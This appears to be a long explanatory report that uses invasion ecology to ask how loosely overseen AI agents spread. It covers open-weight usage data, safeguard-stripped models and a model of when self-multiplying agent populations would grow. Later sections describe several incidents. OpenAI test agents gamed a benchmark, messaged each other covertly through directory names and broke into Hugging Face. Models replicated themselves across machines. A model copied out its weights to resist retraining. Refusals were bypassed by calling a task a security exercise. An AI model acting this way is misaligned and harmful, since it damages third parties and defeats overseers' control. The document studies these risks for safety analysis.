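| Established plants, worldwide | 20% | 59% |
| Established plants, tropical islands | 33% | 74% |

Waiting until a species has established makes the test more informative, but by then keeping the species out is no longer an option.

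### What these findings would predict for AI agents

The nearest counterparts to fast growth and heavy seed production are probably low price, speed and skill. These would help a new agent compete with whatever a customer already uses. But most new agents are cheap and fast, so these traits would do little to predict which of them will spread. Weak alignment has no counterpart in the plant studies. Its effect would depend on what it allows an agent to do, and the Austrian results suggest that the value of this would vary between markets. For example, an agent that never refuses is attractive to fraudsters but of no particular interest to bookkeepers.

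The findings on founders suggest that the number of releases matters. Ecologists distinguish propagule pressure, which is how many individuals of a species are introduced and how often, from colonisation pressure, which is how many species are introduced. Uploading one model to many sites resembles propagule pressure, and uploading many different variants resembles colonisation pressure. Suppose each variant has an independent 1% chance of gaining lasting users. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten variants and 63% with a hundred. Making a single variant attractive enough to double its chance would only raise that chance to 2%.

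Variants of the same model would often fail for the same reasons, so a hundred of them count as fewer than a hundred independent attempts. The critical range of 10 to 100 shouldn't carry over either, because it comes from populations that can fail to find mates or die out in a bad season, and a model stored on disk faces neither risk.

If enemy release works for agents as it seems to for plants, moving to a host without monitoring would remove a real burden, but many agents would still fail to spread. The advantage would also shrink as hosts and security companies adapted. Biotic resistance suggests that popular, well-aligned agents would slow newcomers but not keep them out entirely. They would slow careful newcomers about as much as careless ones, which would also make it harder to replace today's agents with safer ones.

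Disturbance would matter most where people's arrangements have just broken down. The device owners whom Claude Code and Codex stopped helping, for example, had a new reason to try something else. A company that dismisses its reviewers and hands out permissions before a deadline creates a similar opening. As with farmland, it would be hard to separate the effect of disturbance from the effect of how many agents are introduced, because companies that are reorganising probably also try more new agents.

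A model hub that tried to pick out, before release, the few variants that will become popular would run into the same trouble as the plant importer. Most of its warnings would be false. They could still help it decide which variants to watch. (Testing whether a model will help with something dangerous is a separate matter, since that doesn't require predicting how many people will use it.)

Taken at face value, the ecological evidence suggests that the number of releases and human disturbance may matter more to the spread of agents than weak alignment itself. The evidence on the number of founders is the most consistent, but it concerns establishment rather than spread, and no plant study could have tested alignment. The causes also overlap, because if some users want models that refuse nothing, people will release more of them, and the effect of a model's trait will look like an effect of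 the number of releases. To separate the two, researchers could release an original model and a less cautious but harmless variant on the same day, with the same publicity, and count how many people still use each a year later.

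## Whether cheap and safeguard-stripped models are gaining users

Without an experiment of that kind, the best evidence comes from records of what people already use. Cheap open-weight models have gained a lot of traffic, though most of it goes to models that still have their developers' safeguards. Safeguard-stripped variants have also multiplied, but people mostly run them on their own machines, where nobody counts their use.

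### Open-weight models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes requests from software to hundreds of competing open and closed models and charges for all of them through one account. It can therefore compare open and closed models directly, which neither a developer such as Anthropic nor a host of open models could do from its own records.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, analysed the service's records from May to September 2025 and found that open models processed only about 21% of tokens and earned about 4% of revenue. This puzzled them, because open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science questions. Users often picked a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue suggested that switching costs, brand loyalty or distrust of foreign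 models might explain this, but they could not separate their effects.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, put open models' share at about a third by late 2025 and described roughly 30% as the current equilibrium. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reported that the share rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the five models with the most weekly traffic were all Chinese and open-weight. On 3 August, according to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google in the number of requests, which Google had led for 51 weeks.

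| | May to September 2025 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens | 21% | 78% |
| Open-weight share of spending | 4% | A little over 25% |
| Average price of open-weight tokens, as a share of the closed price | 16% | About 10% |

The 2025 column comes from Nagle and Yue, who estimated spending from listed prices, and the 2026 column from OpenRouter, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The last figure follows from the two above it. If open models have 78% of tokens and about 26% of spending, their relative price is

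(0.26 / 0.78) / (0.74 / 0.22) ≈ 0.10

OpenRouter stresses that closed models still receive nearly three quarters of spending, even though open models now get most of the traffic. But open models' share of spending has risen about sixfold since mid-2025.

Whether open models have outcompeted closed ones on the service depends, as before, on whether outcompeting means taking a larger share of traffic or reducing rivals' use. Closed models' share fell from 69% to 22%, but total traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to 250 trillion, so closed models' traffic still grew about fifteenfold, from 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion.

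The ratio of open to closed traffic rose from 0.45 to 3.5 in just under twelve months, an advantage of about 19% a month. This corresponds to a g/h of 1.19 in the earlier formula for a compounding advantage. The selection argument depends on this kind of measurement, but this one compares open models with closed ones, and nobody has the equivalent figure for loosely overseen agents.

Some of the traffic on the service comes from promotions and could disappear when they end. Aubakirova and colleagues noticed that xAI's traffic, long dominated by programming, changed abruptly around the time the company offered its model for free through consumer apps. But open models mostly kept their 2025 gains beyond the weeks after a release. As a group they now look established in the ecologist's sense, though users abandon most individual models quickly. After five months, only about 40% of the most loyal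 early users of two popular closed models, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, remained, and later groups left faster. Some people who had left DeepSeek's models came back after a month or two, presumably because they had tried the alternatives.

### Why the share rose in 2026

Low prices can't be the whole explanation, because open models were already about six times cheaper in 2025, when they had only a fifth of the traffic. The price p in the cost formula C = p + q × D was low all along, but the probability of failure q was too high for much of the work. OpenRouter reports that only a few developers had models that performed well as agents in January and February 2026, and that open-weight models caught up as the year went on.

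Agents also made price matter more. Their share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. An agent typically resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step, so the average agent request in October was 86,200 tokens long, compared with about 3,500 for a person's.

If an agent's job takes 112 requests of that length, matching the average number of turns in an agent's conversation, it uses about 9.7 million tokens. The job costs about $1.16 at $0.12 per million tokens, the average price agents paid in early November, and $11.60 at ten times that price. A person who sends six requests of 3,500 tokens pays less than a cent at the usual price for such use, and less than ten cents at ten times that price. Few people would change models to save about eight cents, but a company that runs a thousand agent jobs a day would save more than $10,000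 daily by switching.

Buyers describe their decisions similarly. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June and expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to CNBC's reporting, which 许 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that using a frontier model for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods".

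Krikorian had used GLM-5.2 to manage his calendar, documents and email, according to *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, an Associated Press report by Chan and O'Brien (2026). OpenAI had suggested that people could trust GPT-6 Astra with calendars and customer records because it was well aligned. At least one well-informed buyer gave that sort of access to a much cheaper model. He may have judged it trustworthy enough, or he may not have thought much about the difference.

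Open models have also become more expensive at times. In August DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, the first increase Mozilla recorded for an open model. In November DeepSeek still had the two busiest models on OpenRouter. This is weaker evidence of user loyalty than it looks, because output makes up no more than about a fifth of an agent's bill. An output token costs on average 28 times as much as a repeated input token, but about 99% of agents' tokens are input. Tripling the output price would therefore raise the bill by less than half and leave most of the price gap with closed models in place.

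### What the token counts leave out

Token counts can overstate the work done by models that take more steps, because agents may reread their history at each step. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its history each time and rereads all of it will process about 5 million tokens in 100 steps, but only 1.3 million in 50. A model that needs twice as many steps therefore processes almost four times as many tokens for the same job. If cheap models need more attempts, their 78% of tokens represents a smaller share of finished work. Spending understates their share, since a dollar buys about ten times as many open-weight tokens as closed ones, but it better indicates which models buyers trust with costly work.

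OpenRouter's figures also leave out requests sent directly to developers, traffic on the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own hardware, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the market in 2025. If that is still roughly right, and open models have 20% of the other 99%, their 78% share on OpenRouter raises their overall share only to 20.6%.

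People who sign up for OpenRouter, which makes it easy to switch models, are probably keener than most to try new ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the study of Hugging Face downloads, rejects OpenRouter as a measure of use because its figures are skewed towards models that people can't easily get through an interface elsewhere. A few models can also swing the totals. In the week to 22 November, a single DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, or 31%, according to Yicai Global's figures.

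A second routing service gives a similar picture. Open-weight models processed 56% of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway in August, according to Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. But Vercel's customers are also developers who want to switch between models, so this confirms the trend among such developers without showing how far it extends. Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers asked about use in general. In it, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to get into finished products. Mozilla blames tooling for that gap, and developers who had given up on open models mostly cited the work of running them. (Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so its report of a weakness is more persuasive than its report of a success would be.)

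Figures for US companies also need care. CNBC reports that Chinese models handled an average of 4.5% of these companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, citing OpenRouter, reports a record of about 58% in July and a brief spike to 63%. Both accounts describe a steep rise, but they may cover different dates or define a US company differently, so neither peak is safe to quote as the definitive figure.

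### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

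The warning about removal seems to conflict with Lindy's experience, since Lindy moved all its traffic from one developer to another within a month. How hard a model is to remove probably depends on how a company uses it. Software that sends requests to a hosted model can often switch to another with a small change. A company that has fine-tuned a model on its own data, adapted its products to the fine-tuned model and sold them to others has much more to undo, and its customers may not know which model they are using. Lindy's switch also shows that leaving an American developer can be easy, so "years" is more plausible for the most deeply embedded models than for the average one.

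The chairs are concerned with where the models come from, which has little to do with how anyone supervises them. If DoorDash replaced a Chinese open model with an American one and left its agents' permissions unchanged, it would satisfy the chairs' recommendation, but its agents would be no more closely overseen. The recommendation could even speed up the spread of open-weight models overall by adding well-funded American ones to the supply.

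### Variants without safeguards

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, made the first large count of safeguard-stripped model variants on Hugging Face. By September 2025 there were 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. Sokhansanj searched for terms that uploaders use, such as "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models whose safeguards nobody had removed. It also misses stripped models whose uploaders didn't mention the change.

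To check whether the variants matched their labels, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Larger variants were not consistently more or less compliant than smaller ones. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so removing the safeguards had not broken the models.

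One of the five unmodified models raised the group's average by complying with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. It was a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a larger one. One model is weak evidence, but the result fits the warning in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that this kind of training, called distillation, may weaken safety.

These tests used single requests, so they measure only whether a model will answer. A harmful agent would also have to carry out a long task without losing track of it. Most of the variants were small enough to run on a home computer, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's study was about 8 billion parameters.

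The variants' combined 43.1 million downloads were only slightly more than the 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary small model from Alibaba. Downloads are not a count of users, and they leave out hosted use, though there seems to have been very little of it. When Sokhansanj looked at OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of the 529 models on offer was such a variant.

That one model in 529 matters for reading OpenRouter's later figures. If the selection has stayed similar, almost none of the open-weight traffic there comes from stripped variants, and a rise from 31% to 78% could happen without any of them gaining users. The hosts behind OpenRouter can also monitor requests and close accounts, so people who want a model that refuses nothing have good reason to run it privately. Routing data would miss these people even if their number had grown sharply.

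The number of variants has grown. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 stripped models of one kind by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. That count is narrower than Sokhansanj's, so the two can't be joined into a single trend. It may also overstate the growth of stripped models as a whole, because some uploaders may have switched to this kind, which a government-supported research consortium found now outnumbers the others.

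More variants mean higher colonisation pressure, which makes it more likely that a few will find lasting users. But WYSU describes the evidence on how people use altered models as anecdotal. Several people on X mentioned using them to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched an attack with one. Security researchers and police also have legitimate uses for such models, such as simulating what a terrorist might try. These accounts don't show how many people use the models, and developers can't count users because the models work without an internet connection.

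### OpenClaw: ordinary models without oversight

An agent can be loosely overseen even if its model hasn't been altered. One example is OpenClaw, software that connects an ordinary model to a user's own computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it under another name in November 2025, and by the end of January 2026 he reported that it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is closer to a bookmark than to an installation, but few projects have received so many so quickly.

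The owner of an OpenClaw agent chooses its model and what it may access, so an agent that runs on Claude can be in the same position as the well-aligned assistant on the hobbyist's laptop. Claude will still refuse to write a phishing message. But if it misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder overnight, the owner won't find out until morning.

The choice of model affects who besides the owner could step in. Anthropic can see the requests that reach its servers and can close an account it believes is causing harm. When a model runs entirely on the owner's machine, nobody outside has those records. Open weights can therefore remove one layer of oversight even if the software and its permissions are identical. This is the best reason to treat the growth of open models as relevant to loosely overseen agents, but it applies to private copies, and OpenRouter's traffic runs on hosted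 ones.

Usage records don't show whether an OpenClaw agent is carefully watched or neglected. OpenRouter identifies agents by their behaviour, including how often they use tools and how quickly they send requests, and it warns that a person could be closely supervising any of them. In October the median gap between an agent's requests was 8.5 seconds, which is long enough for someone to follow along and approve the occasional risky step, but hardly long enough to approve every step.

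### Attacks in autumn 2026

Criminals are the clearest case of users who want cheap agents and don't bear the harm they cause. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not otherwise new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

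Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total includes those that didn't. One flaw in widely used software, or one compromised supplier, can also lead many organisations to report breaches at once, so a 16-day count may not represent the months that follow.

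Lower costs can cause a rise like this even if attackers gain no new abilities. Suppose a successful break-in is worth $5,000 to a criminal. If each attempt costs $10, attempts cover their cost only if at least one in 500 succeeds. If the cost falls to $1, one success in 5,000 is enough, and many better-defended targets become worth trying. Basic defences also become more valuable, because anything that pushes the success rate below one in 5,000 makes attempts unprofitable again.

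The British account doesn't show that stripped variants drove the rise, since criminals may also have got help from models that still had their safeguards. It mentions cheap open models, which an attacker might use with their safeguards in place by presenting each step as routine security work. It also mentions resold access, which presumably covers closed models with safeguards of their own. Anthropic's report on misuse likewise described criminals who had tried to use Claude.

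### Separating price from alignment

Usage on OpenRouter is strong evidence that buyers prefer cheap models once they are good enough. Open models gained share when their quality caught up, and they gained most when agents were making any difference in price add more to the total bill. But this evidence is observational. The rising share coincided with many new releases as well as lower prices, and a company that wants to keep its data on its own machines may choose open weights whatever they cost.

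These records include the model, the tokens and the payment, but nothing about alignment, such as whether the model refused requests it should have. One can't infer alignment from price or openness either, since the three safest models in the comparison of 32 were all open-weight. Nagle and Yue weighted benchmark scores by traffic to see how capable the average open model in use was. Someone could do the same with safety-test scores to find out whether traffic is moving towards models that refuse less. The result would still depend on tests that miss rare situations, and it wouldn't measure oversight.

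Download counts help separate demand for fewer safeguards from the effect of price, because a stripped variant and its original are usually both free and take about the same hardware to run. If most users strongly preferred models that refuse less, the variants should rival the originals, but thousands of variants together drew only slightly more downloads than one original. The comparison somewhat favors official releases, since they come first and carry a well-known name, and automated systems download them repeatedly. Still, the gap is so wide that general demand for models without safeguards was probably modest in 2025. This doesn't rule out intense demand among a few people who could do serious harm.

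Even if open models did go along with looser oversight, the move to them could matter much less than the growth of traffic as a whole. Suppose that loosely overseen agents produce 10% of closed-model traffic and 20% of open-model traffic. (Both percentages are invented, and tokens are only a rough stand-in for agents.) These agents would have produced 13.1% of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025, when open models had a 31% share, and 17.8% in late November 2026, when open models had 78%. Their traffic would have grown about 63-fold, with the shift to open models accounting for a factor of 1.4 and the growth of total traffic for a factor of 46.

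## Whether agents could multiply without being adopted

OpenRouter's traffic grew because customers chose to send requests and paid for them. An agent that could obtain computing power for itself and use it to start more agents could spread without customers, even if nobody found it useful.

*Ecology of AI Agents* lists several ways agents could multiply without being adopted. They could steal API keys, the passwords that give software paid access to a hosted model, and run more agents on someone else's account. They could break into computers and install an open-weight model there. They could copy their own weights to an outside server (self-exfiltration), or recruit agents that are already running. Criminals already do something similar when they hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, known as "cryptojacking".

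Agents that spread by breaking into computers would escape most of the checks that favour careful agents. No buyer would weigh such an agent's price against the damage it might do, and the owner of the stolen machine would bear both. Developers of aligned agents couldn't copy the tactic, since a well-aligned agent wouldn't break into computers to multiply. Only poorly aligned agents, and agents whose operators wanted them to spread, could grow this way.

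### When a population of agents would grow

Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka built the model to work out when such a population would sustain itself, and published it in *Ecology of AI Agents* in October 2026. They count "units". A unit is a running AI system that can help add more units, including its model, tools, memory and computing budget. A copied weights file doesn't count until it is part of a running system. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. An agent that somebody else started counts once it joins in.

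Suppose first that the units work independently. During each interval, every unit makes one attempt to add more. Let q be the probability that an attempt succeeds, κ the average number of units that a success adds, and μ the share of existing units lost over the same interval, for example because their budgets run out or a defender finds them. If there are N units, the expected change per interval is

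N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. If a fifth of the units disappear in each interval (μ = 0.20) and each success adds one (κ = 1), q must exceed 0.20. Starting with more units doesn't change this threshold. With q at 0.10, a hundred units would gain 10 and lose 20 in each interval, and ten thousand would gain 1,000 and lose 2,000.

Collaboration changes this. Suppose that all the units now work on one joint attempt, and that a success lets the population add κ units for each existing member. They might find a flaw in a common server program, for instance, which each of them could then use on different machines. A larger group can divide up the search and share what it finds, so its probability of success, p(N), rises with its size:

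p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success probability of a group of a known size, N_ref, and β is the "collaboration gain". Each doubling of the group multiplies its probability of failure by 2^(−β). The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. Solving for N gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

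A smaller population shrinks and a larger one grows, which is a strong Allee effect. (The name comes from the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone.)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds with probability 0.10, the break-even probability is 0.20 and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The critical population is then

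16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would find that they couldn't sustain themselves, and it might conclude that the model was safe in this respect. But 500 copies of the same model would be expected to grow in number.

Now suppose that defenders double the loss rate. The break-even probability rises to 0.40, and the critical population becomes

16 × (0.90/0.60)^(1/0.035) ≈ 1.7 million

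Doubling the losses raised the threshold about 3,700-fold because the collaboration gain is so small. Each doubling of the group reduces its probability of failure by only 2.4%, so going from 16 agents to 32 raises the chance of success from 10% to about 12%. Starting from 16 agents, it takes almost five doublings to reach 20% and almost seventeen to reach 40%. The other inputs also have large effects.

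| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Loss rate doubles, so break-even is 0.40 | 1.7 million |
| Success probability at 16 agents is 0.15 | 90 |
| Collaboration gain doubles to 0.07 | 86 |
| Collaboration gain halves to 0.0175 | 13,400 |

### How far to trust the threshold

Nobody has measured the collaboration gain for the task of adding agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for one, four and sixteen copies of GPT-5.6 Sol on two other tasks. The gain was between 0.025 and 0.069 for exploiting software flaws, and between 0.113 and 0.328 for difficult web searches. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka treat the results as a check on the formula's plausibility. Even the narrower range, for exploits, leaves the threshold very uncertain: it runs from about 90 to about 1,800 agents if the break-even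 probability is 0.20, and from about 5,700 to 177 million if it is 0.40.

The formula also assumes that useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka tried three alternatives, keeping the example's other numbers. If agents duplicate some of one another's work, so that useful work grows as N^0.72, the threshold rises from 463 to about 1,700. If a shared bottleneck, such as a single coordinator, makes useful work level off, the threshold is about 550 in their illustration, but no population would grow if the collaboration gain were below about 0.026. If agents in large groups interfere with one another, the population grows only between about 760 and 2,600 agents and shrinks outside that range, so it would never grow without limit.

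The model has no limit on resources. Because κ is constant, the millionth agent can find a vulnerable machine or a stolen password as easily as the hundredth. In reality, agents would use up the easiest targets first, κ would fall, and growth would slow or stop. This affects how large a population can become more than whether a small one can start growing.

The assumption of constant losses matters for both. It implies that an agent in a population of a million is no more likely to be found than one in a population of ten. But a large outbreak would attract attention, and one security update could remove thousands of agents that relied on the same flaw. In the example, each doubling of the group adds about two percentage points to its chance of success. If each doubling also raised the break-even probability by three points, a group that started below break-even would never reach it. Loss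 rates could instead fall as groups grew, if larger groups were better at hiding.

The equation also follows the average outcome, which can differ a lot from a typical one. Suppose that a fifth of the agents disappear in each interval and that a success adds one agent per existing member. A group of 600 then has a 21% chance of growing by 80% and a 79% chance of shrinking by 20%. On average it grows by 0.7%. But one success and four failures would leave it at 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 74% of its starting size, so most such groups would dwindle while a lucky few became very large. With these numbers, a typical group grows only if it starts with more than about 7,800 agents. (If each interval brought only small gains and losses, the difference would almost vanish.)

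Neither 463 nor 1.7 million is a forecast. Crawley and Tanaka say they aren't trying to make precise predictions, and that their model can't show whether any current population is near a threshold. But the model does give a good reason to distrust tests on small groups. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem, while its published results for groups of agents on security tasks cover at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to enlarge their populations gradually in controlled environments and to re-estimate the threshold for every new model.

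### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents in an OpenAI test environment attacked Hugging Face together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their report on the same day in August as OpenAI's own technical report.

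The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of them, starting on 7 July. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the test without its products' safeguards against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

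Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no internet access. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they later discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents found one another through Artifactory, a store of software packages they could all reach. On 8 July an agent noticed that it could create directories there and other agents could read the names. It asked for help by putting its question in a directory name. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting messages this way, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They developed ways to address messages, split up large files and keep agents from interfering with each other's work. After some agents impersonated others, the group added cryptographic signatures.

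OpenAI found that since May, agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory during the research model's training, and that training had sometimes rewarded this.

Some agents took charge. One with a much larger computing budget than most took over the first agent's project and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have done alone.

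Most of this effort was based on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that counted as correct answers, but they didn't submit them because they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have had perfect scores immediately. They spent days trying to fool the nonexistent grader, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked.

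On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. The next morning an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands on those servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

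The largest part of the attack ended at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. No defender caused this. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed the agents, because none of them had mentioned that their budgets were about to run out together. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI had received an alert about similar activity on 27 June, but its on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. It didn't link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a day after a separate alert. It then stopped ExploitGym, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every job using that family of research models and locked away their weights. It found and shut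 down one more version on 29 July.

Crawley and Tanaka's definition counts recruits as additions, so by that definition the population on the message board grew from one to about 1,200 in five days. But OpenAI had started all the recruits and was paying to run them. The group could not grow beyond the agents OpenAI had launched, and OpenAI could end it by switching them off.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had faked, though the fakes the researchers found were small tests. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the result, reports that using its normal product software and instructions made the models over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure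 in preliminary tests. If that is even roughly right, how dangerous a model is depends heavily on how someone runs it.

### Breaking in, breaking out and lasting escape

News reports often described the agents as having "gone rogue", which can mean several things. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that agents have already broken into systems they had no permission to use and broken out of environments meant to confine them, but that full escape remains hypothetical. A lasting escape would require an agent to keep running somewhere that neither its developer nor the owner of the hardware could stop it.

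The agents that attacked Hugging Face did the first two. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents broke in but did not need to break out, because someone had left internet access open. In August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people and organisations during its tests, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Among other things, the models tried to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project.

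None of these was a lasting escape. On Hugging Face's machines, the agents installed a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. The models that wrote the commands were still running for OpenAI, so once OpenAI stopped them, the script would have received no new commands. Alan Woodward, an outside expert, told Scientific American, "Was this really running amok? No." That seems fair if running amok means escaping human control for good, although Hugging Face still suffered a serious break-in.

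### What replication tests have found

To keep running elsewhere, an agent would need a working copy of a model there. Researchers test the ability to create one separately from the tendency to do so. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports new results from the research group Palisade and summarises earlier ones, including those of RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tests whether copies can also persist.

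| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| RepliBench (2025) | On 15 of 20 groups of component tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries |
| Pan and colleagues (2025) | A Qwen model copied itself in 70% of runs when it already had access to the target machine |
| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 |
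| Raizada and colleagues (2025) | Models met significant obstacles to persistent replication, such as losing track of context |
| Air and colleagues (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a machine and installed a working model in 81% of runs. GPT-5.4 and the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B each did so in 33% |

Progress has been fast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in only 6% of runs in Air and colleagues' tests. Opus 4.6 came out nine months later, and several stronger models have appeared since. But these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15%. The Claude and GPT models also had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead of copies of themselves.

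In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine. No person intervened after the first prompt. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

The machines in these tests were easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw, no defences and hardware powerful enough to run the model, and the agent knew where to find each machine. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet.

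Crawley and Tanaka's rule for independent agents gives a rough idea of how large that obstacle is. Suppose each attempt takes an hour, each success adds one copy, and a copy survives for ten days on average. (Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time that companies take to detect an intrusion.) About one copy in 240 disappears each hour, so μ is about 0.4%. A success rate of 33% is about 80 times the rate needed to sustain the population. But if only one attempt in a thousand reaches a suitable machine, the success rate drops to 0.033% and the population dies out. To break even, about one attempt in 80 must reach a suitable machine. The requirement could be looser, since an agent might rule out most unsuitable machines in seconds.

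Agents could also rent their hardware. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour, or at most about $1,500 a month. A fraudster's agent might earn that much, although its payments would leave a trail. The forum essay *The Next Ecology* estimates that the hardware for one of the most capable models costs about a million dollars, but still predicts that models will be replicating their own weights by the end of 2027. That is one writer's guess, but the trade-off is real, because the models most able to break into machines are also the hardest to run on them.

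Agents that can replicate might not try to. The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests. But Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, so they had no particular reason to multiply.

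However, a person can get an agent to try to multiply with a single prompt, as Air and colleagues did. Alignment matters directly here, because Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused to start in 62% of its runs on the first machine. But its refusals were inconsistent, and researchers could get around them by calling the task a security exercise. Someone using a variant with its safeguards removed would probably not need to do that.

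### Copying prompts and memories instead of weights

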